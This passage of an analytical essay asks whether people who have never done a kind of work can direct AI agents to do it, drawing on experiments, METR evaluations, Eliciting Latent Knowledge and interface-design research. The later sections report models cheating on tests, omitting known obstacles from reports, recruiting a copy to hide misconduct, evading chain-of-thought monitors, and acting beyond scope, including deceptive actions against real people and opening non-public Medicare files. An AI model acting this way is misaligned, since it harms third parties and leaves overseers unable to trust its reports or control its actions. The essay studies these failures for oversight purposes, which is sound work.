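With AI, all three groups planned about equally well, and the marketers wrote almost as well as the analysts. The technologists' articles scored about 15% lower than the analysts' and about the same as articles other technologists wrote without AI, which averaged 3.42. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, instead gives 3.42 as the technologists' score with AI, which makes the gap about 13%. Rand also reports that AI cut the average writing time from 87 minutes to 22.

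The marketers are the most encouraging case for the counterargument. They had little or no experience writing these articles, but they knew what a good one looked like, and with AI that was enough. Olga Pirog, who used to run IG's work on data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the tools gave them the hands-on skills they lacked. They had presumably learned to recognise good writing by working near people who produced it, much as Collins picked up interactional expertise from physicists.

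The technologists had no such background. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that they treated the articles like technical documentation. They cut phrases meant to attract customers, made articles too short to do well in search engines, and removed the lines inviting readers to take the next step. One data scientist hadn't understood what the AI was trying to do, so he added "random stuff" to make his article sound more like marketing. Bojinov also worked on the experiment.

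The technologists' changes often made the AI's draft worse, so some of them might have done better by leaving it alone. If so, the lesson would be that people who can't judge the work should interfere less, rather than that AI needs to be paired with an expert. But Harvard Business Review reports that many technologists simply copied and pasted the AI's suggestions, so bad editing can't be the whole explanation. Comparing their articles with unedited drafts would help settle this.

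The experiment is also weak evidence about how well people choose goals. Planning meant working out the structure, keywords and main points of an article, which people can do by following a template. Somebody else had already decided that the website needed articles. The grades came from inside IG, so a high score doesn't prove that an article attracted any customers. The experiment started with only 12 web analysts, and some of them worked without AI. The researchers designed it in 2024, and today's models might write a draft that needs less judgement to finish.

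### Two research questions and two rejections

Articles and prototypes take an afternoon, but in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents nearly a week to work on questions whose answers weren't yet public. They worked with the researchers who wrote two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how far people can control the persona a language model adopts. The other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model has learned from.

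For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra money for computing. It could run experiments, search the web and delegate tasks to other agents. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of 11 specialist collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

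The authors rejected both papers, with scores of two and one out of six. The agents started with reasonable ideas, some close to the authors' own, but abandoned the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on changes in data, objected that its agent had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no such signal could work. Both agents left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

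This result matters to goal-setters because the goals were good. People who had spent months on each question chose it, stated it and helped set the budget. The agents still did not succeed, which suggests that directing an agent takes more than a worthwhile goal and a clear request.

The agents had warning of these failures. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but it included them in a long list of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Someone without a background in AI could have read all these reviews and still not known which criticism was fatal. She might also have relied on an outside reviewing tool that recommended accepting early drafts, as both agents did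 in their final reports.

Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't be sure how good the AI reviewer was. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The experiment shows what happened when experts set the goal and then left the agent to work alone. A more involved expert might have got a publishable paper. On the second day, for example, they could have told the agent to try a larger dataset before giving up on its best idea. It would have been interesting to give a third person, with no knowledge of the field, the same chance to intervene.

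Two papers is a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol led to similar failures, which makes it less likely that the problem was specific to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, so these results could soon be out of date.

### When errors look like success

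Directing unfamiliar work looks fairly easy in the Claude Code study and harder in the other three. One explanation is that the studies cover different kinds of mistakes.

Much everyday programming produces something people can check by trying it, such as a booking page. If it doesn't work, they can describe the problem and the agent can try again, which would explain why lawyers and managers do well at programming with agents.

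Ma and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which the mistake looked like a success. An accuracy of 90% would reassure almost anyone who didn't know why it was suspicious. At IG, the technologists thought an article was better without its sales pitch, because they believed they were supposed to produce something clear and direct. In both cases, people could see the result but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

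Domain expertise helps with mistakes like these, since a data scientist knows to ask where the labels came from and a marketer knows what a sales pitch is for. It may not help when the mistake is unrelated to the domain, as with the script that sent an accountant's ledger to an outside website. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) warns that people who aren't programmers can now put an application online without understanding it, leaving the agent's security decisions unexamined.

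The people most exposed to mistakes in AI-written code may also be the least inclined to look for them. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), which examines AI-written code for construction safety, cites earlier studies in which non-technical users often relied on the code completely. Most described the tool only once and accepted the result. That may be fine when little is at stake, but a wrong safety calculation can look as tidy as a correct one, so these users could miss the error.

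The evidence supports a limited version of the counterargument. People can direct agents in a trade they have never practised if they understand the problem and if mistakes show up in terms they understand. IG's marketers are the clearest example. We still lack a good test of people who know a field well, have never done the work in it, and face a mistake that looks like success. The experts in Ma's study had done the work, and Anthropic's ratings don't distinguish people who had from those who hadn't.

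Even IG's marketers had learned their judgement in a company where people wrote articles. Pirog told Harvard Business Review that nobody can develop taste or judgement without doing the work, and that companies which hire only experts to edit AI drafts will run out of experts. She used to think that novices had to work through hundreds of drafts, but now thinks that companies should teach them what makes the writing good. These views are hard to reconcile unless a few drafts are enough, and nobody has yet tested that by training a generation of marketers this way.

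## Do AI agents make leaks rarer or more dangerous?

People direct unfamiliar work fairly well when its mistakes show up in terms they understand. A goal-setter could also do without execution experience if agents leaked so rarely that she hardly ever needed it. But she suffers most from the leaks she doesn't notice, and those may not become rarer even if leaks overall do.

### An agent that can look underneath

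Joel Spolsky argued that leaks force people to learn what a layer hides. An agent can do much of that learning for them. For example, an email might never get forwarded because a file server was down when it arrived. Someone who read only the mail program's log or only the file server's log would learn little about the cause, but an agent that can read both could match the times and find it in minutes. An agent fixing a slow Ruby on Rails page can likewise inspect the code, the queries Rails generates from it and how the database runs them, then change the code and time the page again.

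Agents seem to be getting better at recovering from faults. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a paper from the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found that agents can complete longer and longer tasks. METR's researchers attribute this mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

Anthropic's records of Claude Code sessions support the same conclusion. The share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% in October 2025 to 19% in April 2026. Part of the fall came from people using the agent more for other things. Running software grew from 14% of sessions to 21%, and writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. But fixing also fell relative to the remaining work, such as building, testing and planning, from about 77 sessions for every 100 of that work in October to 48 in April.

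The figures could have fallen for at least three reasons. Agents may be writing better code, or they may be fixing their mistakes in the same session, so that nobody has to come back later. Either would be good news. But the figures would also fall if more of the faults went unnoticed, because people don't return to repair a fault they haven't seen. Nobody can rule this out from the transcripts.

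### Typical and dependable performance

METR's main measure is the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements are unreliable above that length. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reads the model's 80% horizon from METR's chart as about four hours. On these estimates, the agent can do two days' work half the time, but only about half a day's work if it has to succeed four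 times out of five.

For most purposes, one failure in five is still far too many. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, but its curve gives a rough idea of where one might fall. The curve assumes that the odds of success depend on task length like this:

odds of success = (H / T)^k

T is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and k measures how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. If the agent reaches those odds when T is a quarter of H, then k is 1, so halving a task's length doubles the odds of success.

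| Chance of success | Odds | Longest task, if H is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 10 minutes |

The last row is the least certain. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the curve has the wrong shape for short tasks. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. The true 99% horizon could therefore be far from ten minutes.

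An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Narayanan distinguishes between an agent that fails at certain tasks and one that might fail at anything, and each description fits part of GPT-5's work. A goal-setter can avoid the tasks the agent always fails only if she can recognise them.

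Agents do worse on real work than on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have results a computer can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on tasks from the company's own research that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October. This progress is rapid but very uneven. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write software for running finished models.

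Naam estimates from these data that agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He is arguing against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but he adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well can be much faster.

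METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements in November. Models kept improving on tasks a computer can check but lagged on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

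So leaks are probably becoming rarer, and fastest in work that is easy to check.

### When rarer leaks do more harm

Suppose a firm's work leaks on 10 of every 100 tasks and its staff catch 90% of the leaks, so one goes unseen. The firm then switches to agents, which leak on only 2 of every 100 tasks, but these leaks are harder to spot and the staff catch only 30% of them, so an average of 1.4 go unseen. Leaks are now a fifth as common, but if every unseen leak does the same harm, the harm from unseen leaks has risen by 40%.

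In general, with N tasks, a leak rate of p and a detection rate of d,

unseen leaks = N × p × (1 − d)

Unseen harm stays at its old level when 2 × (1 − d) = 1, so the firm's staff have to catch at least 50% of the agents' leaks to keep it from rising. If leaks fell far enough, for example to one task in 100, unseen harm could not exceed the old level even if the staff caught none of them.

The model leaves out the cost of the leaks people catch. The staff used to catch nine per 100 tasks and now catch 0.6. If c is the cost of a caught leak as a share of the cost of an unseen one, the old total was 9c + 1 and the new one is 0.6c + 1.4. The agents are cheaper overall if c exceeds about 5%. A firm that spends an afternoon repairing each leak it catches might be right to switch to agents even though more leaks get past it.

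The model also leaves out how much work the firm takes on. If agents are cheap enough for the firm to take on five times as many tasks, it will have seven unseen leaks where it used to have one. The model also ignores that some leaks are much worse than others, that they can take anywhere from a week to ten years to come to light, and that several may happen together. It treats the leak rate and the detection rate as independent, when one may well affect the other.

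The detection rate can fall without any increase in unseen leaks. If agents eliminated the nine leaks that the staff would have caught, the staff would catch none of what remained, but the firm would still have only one unseen leak. Unseen leaks increase only if agents introduce new hidden leaks or people get worse at noticing leaks.

### Errors that look like success

Companies train agents partly by rewarding results that pass an automatic check. This removes errors that the check detects but not those it misses. It can also reward a model for passing the check without doing the task.

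METR (2026) ran into this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The model's estimated 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
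|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these estimates robust. Its staff found the cheating through automatic searches and human review. A goal-setter who sees only whether the work passed its tests has to count every passing attempt as a success, so the model looks more than twenty times as capable to her as it does under METR's usual scoring.

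Other errors involve no cheating but are hard for a non-specialist to see. The blogger Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, which describes "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in exercises with teams of scientists. The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work. A reader outside the field would see a well-referenced proposal. OpenAI's researchers have the same trouble with their agents, and TechRadar notes that work that looks complete can need substantial correction.

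Execution experience helps with errors like these, though so might a few years of reading proposals in the field.

### Reports written by the system being judged

When an accountant asks her agent what it did, the agent is describing its own work to the person judging it. Managers slant their reports when head office judges them by the figures, and training may put similar pressure on agents.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that the system that acted may also explain the action, validate it and state how confident it is. They examined which controls were clearly described in 63 public sources about agents, including papers and technical documents. Monitoring records were clearly described in 37 sources, but a validator independent of the agent in only four, and a way to recover from a wrong action in two. These counts don't estimate how common the controls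 are, because companies may have controls they don't describe in public, and Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that were detailed. Still, a buyer usually couldn't find out from documents like these who checks an agent's work.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were both more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most other alignment tests, they did about as well as the earlier model. The comparison doesn't show how often omissions happen, but they matter a great deal to anyone who relies on the report. If the builder leaves the soft clay out of his weekly report, the client has a silent failure, even though the builder knew about the problem.

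Agents can also conceal problems more actively. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misconduct.

### Actions that reach beyond the task

A specification usually doesn't mention the many things an agent should leave alone, because nobody could list them all. The agent can therefore deliver exactly what the goal-setter wanted while doing harm somewhere she never checks.

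In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with AI agents using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, some of it directed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 was the clearest example AISI had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically told to.

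The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, and the task itself was about attacking computer systems. The agents didn't break out of their test environment. According to AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes, the attempts failed, AISI knows of no real-world harm, and AISI is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but most goal-setters don't have a security team that could do the same.

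A case at OpenAI took much longer to come to light. In June 2026, one of its agents opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The company didn't learn of this until August, and nothing it was looking at before then gave it a reason to ask. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case favours testing, since OpenAI found the problem before the model reached the public. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

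Experience of the work wouldn't help much with leaks of this kind. A bookkeeper of thirty years knows how a ledger goes wrong, but she has never had reason to ask whether a human assistant used someone else's computer to match invoices.

### Fifty branches, one bookkeeper

A company has 50 branches, each with its own bookkeeper. When a new tax rule comes in, each bookkeeper has a 2% chance of misreading it, independently of the others. On average, one branch gets it wrong. The chance that at least one does is about 64%, but the mistake is easy to find because that branch's figures look different from the rest.

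The company then replaces the bookkeepers with 50 copies of one agent, which also has a 2% chance of misreading the rule. On average, one branch still gets it wrong, but now there is a 2% chance that every branch does and otherwise none do. Mistakes are much rarer, but when one happens, head office has no correct branch to compare against.

Real copies wouldn't behave quite so uniformly, because an agent's answers vary, but they can still share a tendency. Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions AISI counted, and the three models that translated a C function for Trail of Bits all made the same assumption. Copies can also affect one another. Scientific American reports that some of AISI's agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have reused.

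One repair can fix a mistake shared by AI agents everywhere, as with compilers, whereas retraining 50 bookkeepers takes months. But somebody has to find the fault first, which took years at the Post Office.

### Bainbridge's argument

These mechanisms would make leaks harder to notice even if people stayed as alert and skilled as ever, and Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that they don't. She was writing about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it failed.

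People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. If designers add an alarm, somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. The operator also can't check the machine's decisions one by one, because designers often use it where it decides faster or better than she can. She can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable in general, and Bainbridge thought this made the operator's job impossible.

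Taking over is difficult for several reasons. Manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who has been controlling a plant by hand also knows its current state, while one who has only been watching has to work it out after the alarm goes off. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault, which hides the fault until the controller can no longer compensate.

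The machine is most likely to fail in unusual conditions, so the person who takes over needs to be more skilled than the average operator. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

Her argument connects how often leaks occur with how often reviewers catch them, two rates that the leak model treated separately. A reviewer at the firm who checks 20 tasks a week would have caught nearly two leaks a week before agents, and would now catch about one every two months. She would see a fifth as many leaks and catch a fifteenth as many, so she would get much less practice and the 30% detection rate may not last.

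As remedies, Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. The firm could likewise slip known mistakes into the work its reviewers check. But nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, as Bainbridge pointed out, and agents may well produce new ones.

Airliners have become far safer as they have become more automated, so her ironies don't prove that automation does more harm than good. But pilots still learn to fly by hand and spend many hours in simulators. Aviation may show that an industry can manage rare failures if it pays for the training. A company that buys agents to cut its wage bill might not want to pay for that training.

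Unlike Bainbridge's operators, whose skill fades, a goal-setter who has never done the work has no execution skill to lose. But her domain expertise could fade in the same way if agents hardly ever gave her a mistake to think about.

### The missing diamond

Someone could in principle have found every leak discussed so far by looking harder. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes a case in which looking harder may not work.

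"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's defences are too complicated for people to follow what the system does with them, so they judge its work through a camera. The system chooses its actions by predicting what the camera will show. If someone took the diamond and left the camera showing a convincing picture of it, people watching the screen would be as pleased as if the diamond were still there.

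To predict that picture, the system may have to keep track of the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Those calculations would then contain the information that the diamond is gone, even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't want to deceive anyone. The problem is extracting that information.

The natural solution is to train an extra component, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to read the system's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People would train it on cases where they know the right answer. But two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. One translates the information in the system's calculations into plain language. The other predicts what a person looking at the camera would believe and gives that as its answer.

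| What has happened | Reporter that translates | Reporter that imitates a person |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond has gone and the camera shows an empty stand | No | No |
| The diamond has gone but the camera still shows it | No | Yes |

The two differ only in the last row. People can't use that row for training, because if the picture fools them they will label it "yes" and reward the wrong reporter.

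They could install more cameras, or give the people who label the cases more time and better tools. Those people could then label some of the third-row cases correctly. But the second reporter can learn to imitate the better-equipped people, and it will still give the wrong answer whenever something fools them.

Another idea is to prefer whichever reporter is simpler. This works if translating the system's knowledge is simpler than imitating a person, which may not be the case if the system represents the world in a way that has little in common with human concepts. For each of many proposals like this, Christiano and colleagues looked for a situation, however unlikely, in which training would still produce the wrong reporter, and they found one every time.

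This is a demanding standard, because a method could fail in some conceivable situation and still work on every system anyone builds. Ordinary training may tend to produce the honest reporter anyway. The incidents of 2026 were also much easier than the diamond case, because METR and AISI found misconduct in records that people could read.

If the hard case does arise, execution experience won't solve it. A security guard who had spent her life protecting diamonds would see the same diamond on the screen as a novice would. The problem is therefore a reason to doubt that any goal-setter, experienced or not, could rely on visible results alone.

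### Monitors, evaluators and model internals

The simplest reply is to have something else check the agent, such as a second AI system that watches its actions and reads its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. This monitor could be useful without solving the diamond problem. In the leak illustration, a monitor that caught about 29% of the leaks the staff missed would bring unseen leaks back down from 1.4 to one. It is less likely to catch those leaks if it shares the agent's training and blind spots.

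METR found the state of monitoring fairly reassuring in June. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved quite openly and OpenAI caught it, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies. METR approved of the company's decision not to train the model against its chain of thought, since such training might teach it to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning. But METR warned that if later models seemed to misbehave less, it would be hard to know why, because they might only have learned to avoid detection.

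OpenAI's own tests have since given some grounds for that worry. GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. By Zvi's account, monitors that saw both the notes and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. He expects that monitoring the notes will soon have little value in the cases that matter most. His prediction goes further than OpenAI's results, but they show a trend in that direction.

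Outside evaluators are another possible check. They can spend weeks on a question a goal-setter wouldn't know to ask, but they depend on the companies for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from their report before publication, saying it was proprietary. Anthropic has also promised six METR staff access much like an employee's, though it can decide how far that access goes.

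The most direct reply to the diamond problem is to study what happens inside the model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the question. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This was also true on harder questions than the classifiers were trained on, though they did less well on these.

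That is evidence that a model can carry correct information that doesn't appear in its answer, and that people can sometimes extract it. But Mallen and colleagues had built the fault and knew all the right answers, so they could tell when a classifier had worked. In the diamond case, nobody outside the system has the right answer to check the classifier's output against. Researchers can make their experiments more like that case by training on easy questions and testing on harder ones, but they still need to know the answers to the hard questions to mark them.

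## What must an interface show to someone who cannot do the work?

Monitors and outside evaluators can check an agent on a goal-setter's behalf, but they usually don't know what she wants the result for. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why that matters. It argues that some checks in computer networks can only be completed with the help of the program that will use the result, however carefully engineers build the layers below.

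### Checking a file from end to end

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets. The network carries the packets to B, which reassembles the file and writes it to its own disk. A disk may corrupt the data, a program may copy a block wrongly, the network may lose a packet, or either computer may crash halfway through.

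Saltzer and his colleagues recommend checking the file at the end instead of trying to make every step extremely reliable, which would take a lot of work and require every program along the way to be correct. Computer A keeps a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents that will almost certainly change if the contents do. Once B has written the file to disk, it reads the file back, recalculates the checksum and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is finished; otherwise, A sends the file again.

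Even with a perfect network, this check would be necessary, because B's disk could still damage the file. Programmers at M.I.T. learned that they needed such a check after relying on a network that checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that join one local network to another, but didn't protect it inside them. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes. It corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare their files with old listings by hand.

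Checks along the way save work. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and doesn't resend it, a file of 100 packets arrives complete only 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. So the network should resend lost packets, but only to make failed transfers rarer.

When an agent matches payments to invoices for an accountant, its tests and monitors are like the checks between gateways. They reduce how often she has to send the work back, but someone who knows what the ledger is for still has to look at it. Saltzer and colleagues make a similar point about receipts. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed that each message had reached its destination, but this was little help to the programs using the network because it didn't show whether the program at the other end had acted on the message. Likewise, an agent's report that it has sent 300 payment reminders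 doesn't establish that the right customers got them.

The file transfer is an unusually easy case, because computer A has the original. The accountant can compare totals with the bank statement, but she has no list of the correct matches, because she needs the agent to produce it. Computer A can also safely send the file again. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a user may be able to restore her files while a message the agent sent remains public. A check at the end is too late for payments and emails, so the interface has to stop the agent before it sends them. Of the 63 public sources that Shi and DiFranzo examined, only six clearly described where the agent stops.

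### Showing operators what a system is for

Someone with no original to compare the result with may still know a law that it must obey. Engineers have used this idea in control rooms for decades. Vicente and Rasmussen, in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, start from the problem that people can't directly see the properties of a complex technical system that matter for its goals. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a reactor whether the cooling is keeping up with the heat. Their solution, ecological interface design, displays a system's purposes and physical constraints alongside the state of its parts.

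Suppose a conventional display shows that a pump is running, a valve is open and a tank holds 500 litres. An ecological display might add that 10 litres a minute are flowing in and 6 are flowing out, so the tank should be gaining 4. If it is gaining only 1, the operator can see that 3 litres a minute are unaccounted for. Because water can't disappear, she can conclude that it is escaping somewhere or an instrument is wrong, even if she has never met this fault and has no procedure for it.

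A person can respond from trained habit, apply a rule to a familiar situation, or work out an answer from knowledge of the system. Vicente and Rasmussen's *On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* aims for interfaces that support all three without making people think harder than the task requires.

*Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces* (Borst, Visser and colleagues, 2019) tested such a display in simulated air traffic control. The display shows the speeds and headings an aircraft could take and marks those that would bring it too close to another. Controllers have a rule of thumb that the slower aircraft should pass behind the faster one. The display shows that there is more free space on that side, which is the reason for the rule. It also shows when a third aircraft has made following the rule unsafe.

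The researchers taught 16 aerospace students five such rules. Eight practised with the diagram and eight with an ordinary radar display, and then all 16 worked without the diagram. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well they detected and resolved conflicts. But the students who had trained with the diagram reasoned more laboriously when they thought aloud, and considered goals beyond keeping the aircraft apart.

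With eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance, and it lasted only two days. Borst and colleagues report that students in earlier six-month studies of process control gained skill and knowledge from ecological displays, but that some learned only shallowly because they didn't reflect on what they saw. A student can use the air-traffic diagram the same way, by moving the aircraft out of the marked zone without asking why the zone is there. Everyone in these experiments practised the task, so the results don't show that a display can replace practice.

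In medicine, a new display has sometimes made people worse at noticing problems. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an experiment in which everyone in the control group recognised that a patient was losing blood, while three people using a new ecological display missed it. Eight participants never looked at the traditional monitor when the new display was available. The designers had included details the participants cared little about, such as temperature, and later rearranged the screen. *A Review of Visual Representations of Physiologic Data* cites another experiment in which people recognised a problem faster with new graphics than with numbers, but no more accurately.

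The overall record is better than these cases suggest. *Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments with favourable results in fields from process control to military command. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Bennett and Flach (2019) reviewed three decades of research and found that the approach had greatly improved performance where physical laws constrain what can happen. Designers had mostly ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information.

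Much of the work people give to AI agents is of that second kind. Some of it does follow something like a physical law. For example, removing duplicate customers shouldn't change the total owed, so a screen could show the total before and after. But no such law determines whether two customers with the same name are the same person.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied what people need to see when they return to work an agent has already done. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and logs its steps with summaries and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

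In the initial study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once. One was to find out how much a family of four would save over four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three participants noticed this, and none of those three got the right answer. Participants found the log long and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

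The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps. A "citation" summary explained the answer in sentences linked to screenshots. A "specification" summary listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, whether the agent had satisfied it, and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged finished answers with each kind:

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
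|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This may be why the flowchart did worst, since it showed a sensible sequence of steps but left out how the agent had carried them out. But each summary came with its own three questions, which could account for some of the difference.

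For the last study, the researchers linked the specification summary to the full log, highlighted the relevant evidence, and compared this interface with the original. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants rejected wrong answers faster with the new interface (230 seconds versus 271), but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

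Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale.

The green ticks beside the requirements probably contributed to this. The researchers based them on the agent's account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a tick. The interface made that account easier to read but added no independent evidence. The M.I.T. programmers had a similar gap in their checks, since their checksum never covered the faulty gateway.

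Participants found the list of assumptions useful. It showed one of them that the agent had chosen the most common dog breed when others were possible. A person can judge such a choice without knowing how to operate a browser or write code. But the list can only include choices that someone has recognised as choices. Another participant could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched everywhere it should have.

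These results probably overstate what a goal-setter could do in an unfamiliar trade. The tasks were everyday ones, and participants in the last study could open a browser and do the work themselves, as many did. An accountant who can't program doesn't have that option when she checks a script.

People also changed their minds about what they wanted. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, and one asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site but was content with five of the six. A specification written at the start may therefore be out of date by the time the agent finishes, even if the interface displays it well.

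### The work that delegation leaves behind

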